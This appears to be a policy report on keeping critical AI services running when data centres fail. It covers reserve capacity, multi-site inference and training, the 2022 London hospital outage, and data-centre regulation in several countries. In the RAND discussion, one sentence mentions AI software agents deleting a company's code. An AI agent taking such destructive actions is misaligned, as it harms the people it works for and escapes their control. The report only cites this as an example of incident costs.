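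The table also shows how long the service would be short of capacity each year if each site were down 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Equal sites | Capacity to survive one loss | Time short per year | Capacity to survive two losses | Time short per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00D | 53 minutes | – | – |
| 3 | 1.50D | 2.6 hours | 3.00D | 32 seconds |
| 4 | 1.33D | 5.2 hours | 2.00D | 2 minutes |
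| 10 | 1.11D | 37 hours | 1.25D | 1 hour |

Using more sites makes the reserve cheaper but also makes it more likely that two are down together. The shortages are milder, though, because ten sites with one spare can still carry 89% of the peak load after losing two, while a service with only two sites stops completely. As with availability zones, all these times are far too optimistic if one event can stop several sites.

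Sites of unequal size need more total capacity than equal ones, because the operator has to plan for losing the largest. If one site has 60% of the capacity and two others have 20% each, losing the large one leaves 40%.

A service doesn't need any spare capacity if enough of its work can wait. If only a share *s* of the peak load is critical, the sites need a total of

nsD/(n − f)

for the critical part. With four sites and *s* = 40%, surviving two losses takes 0.8*D*, which is less than the service needs on an ordinary day. The operator only has to make sure that the other 60% of the work gives way.

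### Why AI chips are hard to keep in reserve

An ordinary cloud company can share one reserve of servers among thousands of customers, because most customers' programs run on similar servers and few customers need the reserve on the same day. AI computing is harder to pool. A large model needs a group of chips with fast links between them, so eight free chips in eight buildings can't run a model that needs eight together. The software may also run on only one type of chip.

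Chips are also scarce. Robin Olds of Cisco, the network-equipment maker, told a conference in 2026 that the largest cloud companies were buying more than they needed and "as much GPU, compute, electronics and optics as they can", according to TechTarget's *Beautiful insanity*. An organisation that waits until its site has failed will compete for chips with those companies and with every other customer of the same site.

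An agreement with a cloud company may not secure machines in an emergency. AWS advises customers to have high enough quotas in their recovery region, but a quota lets a customer rent machines only if some are free. After the strikes of March 2026, AWS rationed new virtual servers across its UAE region. In such a shortage, customers can depend only on capacity they have reserved, and preferably are already running.

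Reserving spare capacity is expensive. If a service needs 1,000 chips and runs on four sites, its owner has to pay for 333 extra to keep it running after losing one site. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the extra chips cost about $8.8 million a year. The owner can recover much of this by using the reserve for work that can stop at short notice, such as training with a recent checkpoint. That work must stop automatically when the critical service needs the chips, and the owner should practise this, because otherwise the reserve can't be relied on.

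### Two hospital data centres in the same heat

Guy's and St Thomas' ran 371 systems for its hospitals and community services in two data centres, one at each of its main hospitals, which backed each other up. One system copied snapshots of servers between them in real time and another made copies overnight. According to the official review by Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the arrangement failed on 19 July 2022, when London reached 40 °C for the first time.

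At Guy's, the air conditioning began to trip shortly after noon, and by 14:16 the data centre had reached 50.3 °C. Staff shut down some of the equipment and planned to move its work to St Thomas', but six minutes later disks at St Thomas' started to fail.

The room at St Thomas' never got hotter than 36.2 °C, which was within the limits for its equipment. According to the review, the suspected cause of the disk failures was a combination of heat, very dry air and old disks. The disks worked in groups of 20 to 22, and each group could lose two without losing data. More disks failed while staff were trying to rebuild the groups.

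Both rooms were back at a normal temperature by 17:20, but the outage lasted for weeks. The real-time copying system needed manual repair because both ends had failed at once. Recovery instructions were on one of the failed servers. Few people understood the old systems in detail, and there were too many of them, too closely linked, to restore quickly. The emergency department's system started to return after five days, and electronic prescribing returned after ten.

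The hospitals did better at limiting data loss (recovery point) than at restoring service quickly (recovery time). The overnight copies limited the possible loss to one day's changes in eleven storage components.

Staff worked on paper in the meantime. In the two weeks when the main patient systems were down, activity fell well below the usual level for July:

| Activity | Share of the usual level |
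|---|---|
| Outpatient appointments | 84% |
| Planned surgical admissions | 71% |
| Diagnostic tests | 68% |
| Referrals received | 64% |

By January 2023 the trust had identified one case of moderate harm, in which a patient could not have a transplant when donor organs became available but later had a successful one. It had also found 20 cases of low harm, such as short delays and minor medication errors.

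The two sites were less than two miles apart, so the review concluded that the trust could have foreseen a heatwave affecting both. A greater distance within London might not have helped, since Google and Oracle also had cooling failures in the city that day. Hosing the outdoor cooling units earlier would have been cheaper than using a more distant site and, the review found, could have prevented the failure. Staff had prepared for this only at St Thomas', where a broken hose connector delayed them. Replacing the air conditioning at Guy's might also have helped, but a request for £195,000 to do so was still awaiting approval. The trust later spent £1.4 million on technology that it had not budgeted for.

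### Shared software, routes and suppliers

The right distance between sites depends on the hazard. A few hundred metres is enough for most fires, but a heatwave or a grid failure can cover hundreds of kilometres. In Bahrain, the war disabled one zone at the start of March 2026 and a second by early April, which was more than the region's redundancy could cover. Sites that depend on the same software, network or company can fail together however far apart they are.

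Cloud companies use control software to create, start and configure servers. This software is most likely to be overloaded or broken after a disaster, which is when a service that has to start 500 servers needs it. AWS notes that a standby depends less on the control software when more of it is already running. On 2 March, only one zone in Bahrain was down, but Kong could not use the other two until critical AWS services responded.

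Control software can also spread a fault between sites. If an operator installs a faulty update at every site in the same hour, all the sites fail together. Updating one site at a time, with a pause to watch for errors, can prevent this, and the only drawback is that it takes longer. AWS also recommends a separate account for each region, so that someone who steals the password for one can't also delete the data in another.

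Users need a working route to whichever site survives. The directory that translates a service's name into a network address can fail while every site is still working, and so can the software that directs users to the nearest site. Two distant data centres may also depend on the same exchange for their cable connections to a city.

Using two cloud companies protects against the failure of either one, but it means building and testing much of the service twice. The protection may also be weaker than it seems, since the two companies may rent space in the same building. An AI service often also depends on the company that provides its model. If all its sites send their requests to that company over the internet, they all stop working when the company's service fails. To avoid this, the operator needs a second model that it has already tested, or one that it can run on its own machines.

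### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Ukraine used to require certain government and private data to stay on servers inside the country. Its parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*.

Ukraine began the transfer within days. According to AWS, rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices reached Kraków, Poland, on a Saturday morning and Ukraine that night. Engineers copied data onto them and took them out of the country. Ukrinform, citing Amazon, reports 10 petabytes of data and 61 government migrations.

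Carrying data in suitcases can be faster than sending it over a network. Ten petabytes is 8 × 10¹⁶ bits, which would take 93 days to send even over a dedicated link carrying 10 gigabits a second (Gbps).

The transfer protected the data from missiles, one of which destroyed a government backup site in Kyiv that same month. RUSI's *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* credits cloud hosting with keeping government registers available despite sustained attacks. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that AWS's decision "saved the Ukrainian government and economy", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). His claim cannot be checked, and both he and Amazon had reasons to praise the project. But the basic benefit is clear, because a strike on Kyiv cannot destroy a copy in another country.

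The move also made offices depend on long-distance connections and foreign companies. An office in Kyiv can reach a register in the city over local cables, but to use one abroad it needs a working connection to the border and beyond, and a foreign company willing to keep serving it. In September 2026, strikes on Kyiv cut off internet customers in other parts of Ukraine because their traffic passed through the capital. Those customers could not have reached data stored abroad that day, even though the data would have been safe. Brookings' *Digital resilience in a time of war* (2024) notes that millions of Ukrainians were not online in the first place.

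A satellite link can replace some of the lost connection. If each record lookup takes 2 kilobytes, a link carrying 100 megabits a second could handle about 6,000 lookups a second, enough for many public services. Bringing back all 10 petabytes over the same link would take 25 years. A country that keeps its data abroad should therefore keep a local copy of the records it uses most.

### Keeping inference running

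Inference is well suited to running at several sites because copies of a model don't need to exchange results. *Introducing multi-cluster GKE Inference Gateway* (Rye and Guedez, 2026) describes Google software that distributes requests among clusters, including clusters in different regions. In a worked example by Google Cloud, the small model Gemma 3 runs on four chips in each of two regions. Requests normally go to the region closest to the user, and to the other region if the closest one fails.

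ITmedia's *「GPUが余っている。だが遅い」はなぜ起こる？* describes a much larger test that Google published in September 2026. The test used about 17,000 servers in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. The software sent requests to another region whenever a cluster had filled 40% of the memory it uses for conversations in progress. Three clusters handled 2.9 times as many requests as one, and the routing reduced throughput by less than 1%. Between 99.87% and 99.95% of requests succeeded.

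These results show that distance reduces performance only slightly in normal operation, but the test covered only one, two and three working clusters, not the sudden loss of a region. Such a loss would add work for the surviving sites. Requests to a language model can run for several minutes, so many would be interrupted and have to start again. The surviving sites would also have to reprocess each conversation from the beginning, because the stored results of earlier processing were in the failed site's memory. The peak demand *D* in the capacity formula should include this extra work.

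Restarting requests is risky if the AI takes actions. An AI agent that orders a medicine just before its site fails may order it again when the request restarts at a second site. Giving each action a unique number lets the pharmacy's system recognise and reject the duplicate.

If the surviving sites can't handle every request, the operator has to decide which requests to serve first. It should make this decision in advance and build it into the software, for example by putting ambulance dispatch ahead of letter drafting. The software also has to send the other users a message to wait before retrying. If every refused request is retried three times within a minute, the sites face up to four times the demand.

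A smaller model on local machines can keep part of the service going when no remote site is reachable. A model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop computer. One with 400 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 400 gigabytes and needs several AI chips. The smaller model will make more mistakes, so the hospital should test it on its own cases beforehand and use it only for tasks it does well enough. The screen also needs to show staff which model is answering.

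The last resort is to work without AI. The London hospitals worked on paper for weeks, although some services had to pause because they had no workable paper version. Manual procedures need printed forms, telephone lists and enough people who still know how to do the work. Those people will become harder to find if staff rely on AI every day and rarely practise without it. Once the system is restored, somebody has to enter the paper records into it.

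### Training that survives the loss of a site

Ordinary synchronous training becomes less reliable when it is spread over several sites, because the whole job stops if any one site does. Operators connect sites anyway because one location may not have enough power or space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to link sites. A round trip over 1,000 km of fibre takes about 10 milliseconds, and faster networks can't remove that delay.

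A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the need for such links by letting sites communicate rarely. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model and trains it separately for *H* steps, using its own share of the data.
2. Each site calculates how far its model has moved from the starting point.
3. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
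4. All of them continue from the updated model.

If θ is the shared model, θₘ is the model at site *m* after its *H* steps, and there are *M* sites, the update in its simplest form is

θ_new = θ − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

where α controls the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. The actual method adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. Sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that *H* can reach 500 with only a small loss of quality.

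In the original DiLoCo, every site still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) removed that requirement. Groups of chips train without waiting for one another and send parts of their models to a central coordinator. The coordinator can continue with an update from only one group, although it waits briefly for more if there is time. A failed group rejoins later and catches up.

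In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, one chip failed about every 26 seconds. Conventional training did useful work 27% of the time, or 58% if the job could shrink to exclude failed chips. Training in eight separate groups raised the share to 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in separate groups through these failures averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for conventional training without failures. The simulated conditions were harsh. At the interruption rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a job would need about 7 million chips to fail that often.

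Training runs at separate locations also provide evidence. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters in four American regions, over links of 2–5 Gbps, more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have been. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters over the ordinary internet, with participants who could join and leave freely. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) joined three supercomputers with different hardware and separate queues for computing time.

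| | Lidin and colleagues | *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* |
|---|---|---|
| Sites working together | 17 on average, at most 20 | 3 |
| Communication | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training | 6% overhead with *H* = 1,000 |
| Departures | Participants came and went, with at least 70 in all | Four, with no training data lost or used twice |
| Quality | Similar to older centrally trained models of its size | Clearly worse than a central run |

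Because of the 20-minute cycle, Lidin and colleagues' participants spent about 94.5% of their time computing. Their model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result does not show that the method can match the best current models.

Studies disagree on how much model quality suffers when training is spread over several sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with the original DiLoCo is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each doubling of sites adds the same proportional penalty, four sites would need about 31% more compute than one to produce an equally good model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss of quality with eight groups, while the three supercomputers produced a model with a perplexity of 34.7 instead of 28.2. (Perplexity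 measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) Model size may explain part of the difference, because the supercomputers trained a small model, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

Whether these methods work at the largest scale is also uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models overall. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per word fragment. That is within the range of those earlier runs. Epoch AI expects leading companies to prefer large data centres with dedicated links. These companies could use the same methods there, but nobody has published a test in which a very large training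 job suddenly loses a whole data centre.

The main benefit for resilience is that every site has a nearly current copy of the model. If a participant in Lidin and colleagues' run disappeared, the others lost at most 20 minutes of that participant's work. A job that lost one of four equal sites would continue at three quarters of its speed, so 30 remaining days would become 40. The job needs no spare computers standing idle, because training can usually finish late. But a thief has more places to steal the model from, and the coordinator also needs a backup at another site.

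### Data-location laws and cost

A law that keeps data inside a country can leave every copy exposed to the same war, storm or grid failure, especially in a small country. Such a law can also stop an organisation from preparing. According to AWS, PrivatBank, a large Ukrainian bank, had made little use of cloud services because the law limited them, and it moved its critical systems only after the authorities suspended the restrictions.

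Governments have good reasons for such laws, including privacy and the fear that a foreign state could read the data or cut off access. As a compromise, Estonia keeps copies of state data under its own legal control in a data centre in Luxembourg, known as a "data embassy". Encrypting a copy and keeping the key at home is simpler, but it protects only stored data, because a service that has to run abroad needs the key there too.

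A hospital that must keep patient records in its own country may be allowed to keep a working copy of an AI model abroad, because the model may contain no patient records. The hospital would still need permission to send patients' details to that copy in an emergency. Lawyers can settle this much more easily in advance than on the day of a disaster.

Storing data is cheap compared with keeping AI chips ready. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, a copy of Ukraine's 10 petabytes would cost $2.4 million a year. The 333 spare chips in the earlier example cost $8.8 million a year for a single service. If they prevented an average of 20 hours of outage a year, each hour avoided would cost about $440,000. That might be reasonable for a national payment system, but a single hospital would do better to share a reserve with others, preferably in places unlikely to need it on the same day.

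### Which arrangement suits which use

The best arrangement depends on how long people can manage without the service and what they can do in the meantime. The recommendations below are starting points that each operator should test against its service's recovery objectives.

| Critical use | Suitable arrangement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls and ambulance dispatch | Active-active at three or more distant sites, with reserved chips | Small local model, then staff working by hand |
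| Hospital records and prescribing | Warm standby in another region, plus dated backups | Local read-only copy, then paper |
| Payments | Active-active, with checks against duplicates | Small offline payments and cash |
| State registers | Live copy abroad, with a pilot light or warm standby | Local copy of the most-used records |
| Daily forecasts and analysis | Pilot light, with reserved time on another cluster | The previous day's results |
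| Training | Off-site checkpoints, or several sites using a method like DiLoCo | Finishing later |

The same use can belong in different rows, depending on how much of the work the AI does. If the AI only suggests which ambulance to send, dispatchers can continue without it, and a warm standby may be enough. If it answers the calls, the service needs the arrangement in the first row, plus enough trained people to answer the phones when no site can be reached.

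## What do governments require of data centres that serve critical uses?

Governments require some data centres to plan for outages, but the rules rarely set a recovery time and usually leave testing to the operator. The strictest rules apply to banks and to the cloud services that governments buy for themselves. An ambulance service that wants its AI to run at three distant sites has to arrange most of that setup by contract.

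| Rules | Physical damage covered? | Who must comply | Who tests recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal cloud requirements | Yes | Cloud companies that serve federal agencies | The company, every year, with an outside assessor |
| US rules for other private sites | Depends on the customer's sector and the state | Varies | Often nobody outside the company |
| UK designation of 2024 | Yes, through government support | Nobody has new duties | Nobody |
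| UK bill of 2025, as introduced | Yes, if it disrupts the computers | Sites of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if in-house | No fixed test, but a regulator could inspect |
| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Yes | Medium and large providers | The operator, and authorities can audit |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Yes | Banks and other financial companies | The company, every year |
| South Korean rules of 2023 | Yes | Large private operators | A ministry inspects their plans |

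### The United States: strict for agencies, patchy for everyone else

The American government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, and data centres are not one of them. They fall partly under information technology, communications and their customers' sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the cybersecurity agency CISA coordinates the 16 sectors with other agencies, mainly through partnerships in which companies share information and receive free services. Representative Andy Ogles has complained that no agency clearly leads on data-centre security, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

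Most of a data centre's duties depend on who its customers are, and few apply simply because it is a data centre. This is a larger gap than the lack of a separate sector for data centres, because CISA already leads on both information technology and communications.

Federal agencies are the most demanding customers. To serve them, cloud companies need approval under the FedRAMP programme, which draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls. For the most sensitive systems, these controls include emergency power, protection against fire and water, and an alternative site far enough away that the same threat is unlikely to reach both sites. The company also has to test its recovery plan every year, including at the alternative site. The catalogue sets no minimum distance between the sites, so an assessor who considers fire but not war might accept two sites that one war could disable.

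FedRAMP doesn't cover services for private hospitals or power companies. The American Security Project estimates that 70–77% of critical-infrastructure operators are private and therefore outside it. These operators follow the rules of their own sector, which can be much looser. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, for example, hospitals must have a disaster-recovery plan for patient data but can skip testing it if they document why testing would be unreasonable.

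Two federal projects could eventually fill part of the gap. Section 1543 of the defence act for 2026 orders the Department of Defense to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on its data systems and the infrastructure behind them. It places no duties on operators. The American Security Project describes the study as concerning cyberattacks, but drones caused the largest data-centre losses of 2026.

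The other project is a set of high-security standards for military and intelligence use, which the AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. The American Security Project wrote in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced them. NIST published a first step toward them in July 2026.

### NIST's draft protects the computers, not the building

NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* covers only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computing and storage. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. Its recommendations are voluntary, and the public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026.

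Only a small part of the draft is about staying in operation. Two of its 14 categories of threat and one of its six groups of remedies mainly concern interruptions. The two threats are hardware failures in very large clusters and attacks that overload a service. Most of the rest of the draft is about theft, tampering, and unauthorised access.

NIST recommends spare hardware, monitoring and checkpoints to protect against hardware failures. It also describes a method called dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines recompute only the part of a training step that the failed machine lost, so the job doesn't have to return to its last checkpoint.

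These measures, like other remedies for a failed server, do little when a whole hall loses cooling. NIST also sets no target for how quickly a site should recover.

Some security advice could make recovery harder. NIST suggests that high-security sites can limit how fast data leaves, which would hinder a thief but also slow off-site backups. At a limit of 1 gigabit a second, a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about 22 hours to copy off-site. An operator could avoid most of this conflict by allowing a faster connection to one approved backup site and encrypting everything sent over it.

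### The United Kingdom: support first, duties later

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy, water, transport and telecoms, according to Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place*. The designation gave operators a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security agencies and help in an emergency, but placed no obligations on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agency Issues New Guidance on Data Center Protection* reports that two British security agencies had already advised operators on protecting the perimeter, the data hall and the supply chain, but this advice was not binding either.

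The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to place legal duties on data centres. As introduced, it would cover sites with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks to their service, report serious incidents within 24 hours and provide a fuller report within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Later regulations would set much of the detail.

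The bill extends rules that have covered hospital trusts in England since 2018. Guy's and St Thomas' therefore already had a legal duty to manage such risks when both its data centres failed in the heat of July 2022. That duty did not ensure that anyone had tested whether the hospitals could cope if both data centres overheated at once.

### The European Union: one directive does the work of two

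The EU adopted two directives together in December 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with physical dangers such as natural hazards and sabotage, and the NIS2 directive deals with network security. The resilience directive includes data centres in its scope but exempts their operators from its duties, because NIS2 already covers them.

NIS2 covers physical damage because it requires companies to protect both their computers and the computers' surroundings against all hazards. A regulation of October 2024 sets out the details for cloud and data-centre companies, which must guard against power failures, fires and floods, and keep backups far enough from the main site to escape a disaster there. They must also test their recovery plans at planned intervals, but the regulation does not specify the interval or a maximum recovery time.

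As a rough rule, the duties apply to providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. Authorities can inspect large providers at any time, but medium-sized ones generally only after signs of a problem. National governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into their own law, and in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so.

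NIS2 covers data centres that provide a service to others, but its preamble excludes those that a company runs only for its own purposes. A company that trains AI models in its own data centre and sells no computing there may therefore fall outside the rules for that site. The British bill would cover such a site if it were large enough.

The resilience directive places separate duties on hospitals and other users of data centres. Governments had until July 2026 to identify which users are critical. The main obligations of critical users begin ten months after they are notified, so many will not have to comply before mid-2027.

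Banks face firmer rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch from the main systems to the backup. Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, also need a second site far enough from the first to have a different risk profile. Of the rules compared here, this requirement comes closest to directly addressing common-cause failures.

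### South Korea: rules for companies, but not for the state

South Korea tightened its rules after a battery fire in October 2022 at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The fire disrupted the country's main messaging service, KakaoTalk, and related payment and taxi services, some of them for days. Since July 2023, operators of large private data centres have had to submit disaster-management plans, and the science ministry checks whether they follow them. The threshold is 22,500 square metres of computer rooms or 40 MW of power capacity. The biggest online services have to submit plans too.

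The government's own data centre in Daejeon was outside these duties when its batteries caught fire in September 2025. The fire directly destroyed 96 systems, but 709 stopped working. Officials had known for three years what a battery fire could do to a data centre, and had required private companies to prepare for one. A law on critical services should therefore cover the state's own sites, and their inspector should not report to the agency that runs them.

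All these thresholds are based on size (megawatts, floor area, staff or turnover), not on how many people would be in danger if the site stopped. A 500 kW room that runs a city's ambulance dispatch would be too small for the British or South Korean threshold. A large site that only trains models would be covered, even though its work can be delayed. Rules for the ambulance service itself can close this gap, but only if they cover the computers it rents.

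### Proposals for a new American sector

The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th critical-infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. The president could do this by amending the 2024 memorandum that lists the other 16. CISA and NIST would then write minimum standards, adjusted for the sensitivity of the work, the size of the site and how much it shares power and water with others. The proposal's summary includes both physical and cybersecurity standards, but the detailed recommendation includes only cybersecurity.

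A permanent body would connect CISA with the agencies responsible for water and energy. It would require operators to map what their sites depend on and run joint exercises in which specialists play the attackers. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because data centres fail through links between systems that different regulators oversee. The American Security Project found no federal agency responsible for the link between water systems and computing.

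Two details would weaken the plan. Its size threshold comes from a 2025 executive order on building permits, which covers projects that add more than 100 MW of load for AI, so it would leave out most sites that serve a single hospital group or city. The plan also relies on a reporting law written for cyber incidents, which probably would not require operators to report a fire or a break-in.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit group, proposes a much wider sector, arguing that no company can defend against these threats alone. Its definition includes AI models, chips and the platforms that serve models to users, as well as data centres, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. A sector this wide would suit defending against attacks that travel through software, but rules about pumps and switchboards would be easier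 to write for a narrower one.

MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reported that all the witnesses at a House hearing in April 2026 agreed that the United States should designate data centres separately, as Britain has. But the British designation created no duties, so copying it would bring data centres attention and support but not minimum standards. One witness, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery (2026), made six recommendations for helping CISA work with owners and operators.

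Former officials doubt that a new sector would work smoothly. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at the Department of Homeland Security, told CyberScoop that agencies would fight over who leads it, as they did over a proposed sector for space. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk centre, said the existing 16 sectors differ widely in how they function. It may be quicker to add individual companies to existing sectors, which CISA's director can do under ANCHOR-CI, a programme the department introduced in July 2026. The government could then choose companies by the services that depend on them instead of by megawatts.

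### CSIS and RAND on priorities

In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (2026), Taylar Rajic of the think tank CSIS urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings on which daily life now depends, as well as the data inside them. The US federal requirements that WilmerHale highlights for data-centre developers support this concern. They are reviews of foreign investment, a data-security programme and export controls, which govern who may own a site or access its data and chips but do not set how soon the site must work again after a fire.

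Brian Jackson of RAND gives an economic reason to care about recovery in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He argues that countries should judge their AI strategies by net benefit, which is what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles incidents better could overtake an earlier adopter.

Suppose country A gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 30 to incidents. Country B starts two years later, also gains 100 a year, and loses only 10. B catches up after *t* years, when

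90(t − 2) = 70t

which gives nine years. If B lost 25 a year instead of 10, catching up would take 30 years, so a small advantage in resilience may come too late to matter. The argument also fails if the leader can use its two-year head start to shut the others out.

Jackson writes mainly about damage that AI systems cause, such as software agents deleting a company's code, not damage to data centres. But the calculation doesn't depend on what causes the loss. An economy that relies on AI for payments and hospital work loses some of AI's benefit whenever the computing stops, so the same reasoning supports spending on second sites and repairs. Working out how much to spend requires an estimate of how often long outages occur.

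### Cost, delay, duplication and secrecy

Regulating critical services rather than every building is the best answer to operators, who can object that new rules would cost too much. Dunton (2025) found that builders often cut physical protection late in a project to save money, which suggests that many would resist a general requirement for more of it. A training run that can finish a week late needs no public rule about its backup power. For a service that can't wait, testing the move to a second site costs little compared with equipment. If 20 engineers each spend ten hours a year on it, at $100 an hour, the labour costs $20,000. A badly planned test can itself cause an outage, but it's better to discover a faulty switch at a quiet time with staff present than during an emergency.

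Delay is a more serious objection while demand for computing exceeds supply. The American Security Project reports that about 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and that only about 1% of existing capacity was available. Slowing construction also delays the spare sites that resilience requires. A 500 MW building at the average American price costs nearly $6 billion. If it stands finished but unused for a month while inspectors demand changes, interest at 5% comes to about $24 million. A month spent reviewing drawings costs far less, because the owner hasn't yet borrowed most of the money. Regulators should therefore settle physical requirements before construction and give existing sites several years to comply.

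Rules can also overlap. According to Mondaq, data-centre operators, cloud companies and managed service providers may each have duties under NIS2, and all three can operate in one building. If a bank is among the customers, DORA applies as well. The EU has tried to limit the overlap by exempting data centres from most of one directive, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting an incident under several laws. Regulators could go further by accepting one another's tests, since a bank's supervisor and a health regulator would learn much the same from one well-documented switch to a backup site.

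The fourth objection is that maps of dependencies and reports on weak points would be valuable to an attacker. This fear is reasonable because government files can leak and the public can request many of them. NIST warned people who commented on its draft that it might have to release their comments under the Freedom of Information Act. American law already protects infrastructure information that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security, but a compulsory map would need its own exemption. Inspectors could also examine the map at the site without taking a copy. Customers need only the date of the last recovery test, how long recovery took and whether the second site carried the full load, so they don't need to see the map.

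Some secrecy hides poor preparation more than it protects the site. The operators whose data centres were struck in 2026 did not disclose the extent of the damage, so engineers elsewhere can't tell which designs limited it. A confidential investigation with published lessons, as in aviation, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Who pays for protection against a military attack?

A private company can't run an air defence, though it can build fire walls and rent a second site. Even in peacetime, aviation law severely limits what an operator may do about a drone overhead, according to the Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026). Local services would handle much of the response to a serious incident, but Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* warns that the nearest police department may lack the staff, training or information to do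 so, and asks the industry to help police prepare.

The division below follows from who is able to provide each kind of protection and who benefits from it.

| Protection | Who provides it | Who should normally pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments, backup power, trained staff | Operator | Operator, through its prices |
| Second site for a critical service | Operator or another cloud company | The organisation that needs the service |
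| Emergency planning | Police, fire service and operator | Local taxpayers, with the operator paying for special training and equipment |
| Heavy concrete or underground space | Operator | Operator and state, in proportion to the benefit |
| Air defence, jamming and intelligence | State | Taxpayers |

It makes sense for the state to share the cost of heavy construction when an outage would hurt the public much more than the operator. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a long outage over the building's lifetime by one percentage point. If the outage would cost the operator $400 million, the measure is worth only $4 million to the operator, which won't build it alone. If the outage would also cost the public $2 billion, the total benefit is $24 million and the measure is worth building. The state would have to contribute at least $6 million.

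Companies may accept subsidies for work they would have done anyway, or build in a dangerous place because taxpayers bear part of the risk. A government could avoid much of this by paying for results instead of construction, for example with a contract that reserves computing at a distant site and withholds payment if the site fails a yearly test. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that industry specialists are urging customers to test their own plans for losing a data centre, which they need to do whoever pays for the building.

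Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so losses from an attack need separate cover. For terrorism, the US government shares insurers' largest losses, and the British government backs Pool Re, a pool into which insurers pay premiums. A similar pool for war damage could charge more for exposed sites and less for those that can move their work elsewhere. It would still need government backing, because one campaign can damage many members' sites in the same month.

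FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) goes further and argues for treating data centres as national defence assets. That would strengthen the case for public funding. The label wouldn't by itself make a civilian site a lawful target, but an enemy would be sure to cite it to justify an attack. Governments can avoid providing that justification by funding the protection of data centres that serve hospitals, payments and emergency services as civil defence, and by keeping military computing in separate buildings.

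Responsibility is least clear when the owner and the site are in different countries. The American Security Project points out that no law defines what the United States owes to privately owned, American-linked AI facilities abroad, or who is liable if a conflict disrupts them. The host country controls the airspace and the fire service and decides when the power can be turned back on, while the customers may be in a third country. Companies planning such sites can at least specify in their contracts who provides air defence, who pays for repairs and when customers may move their data out.
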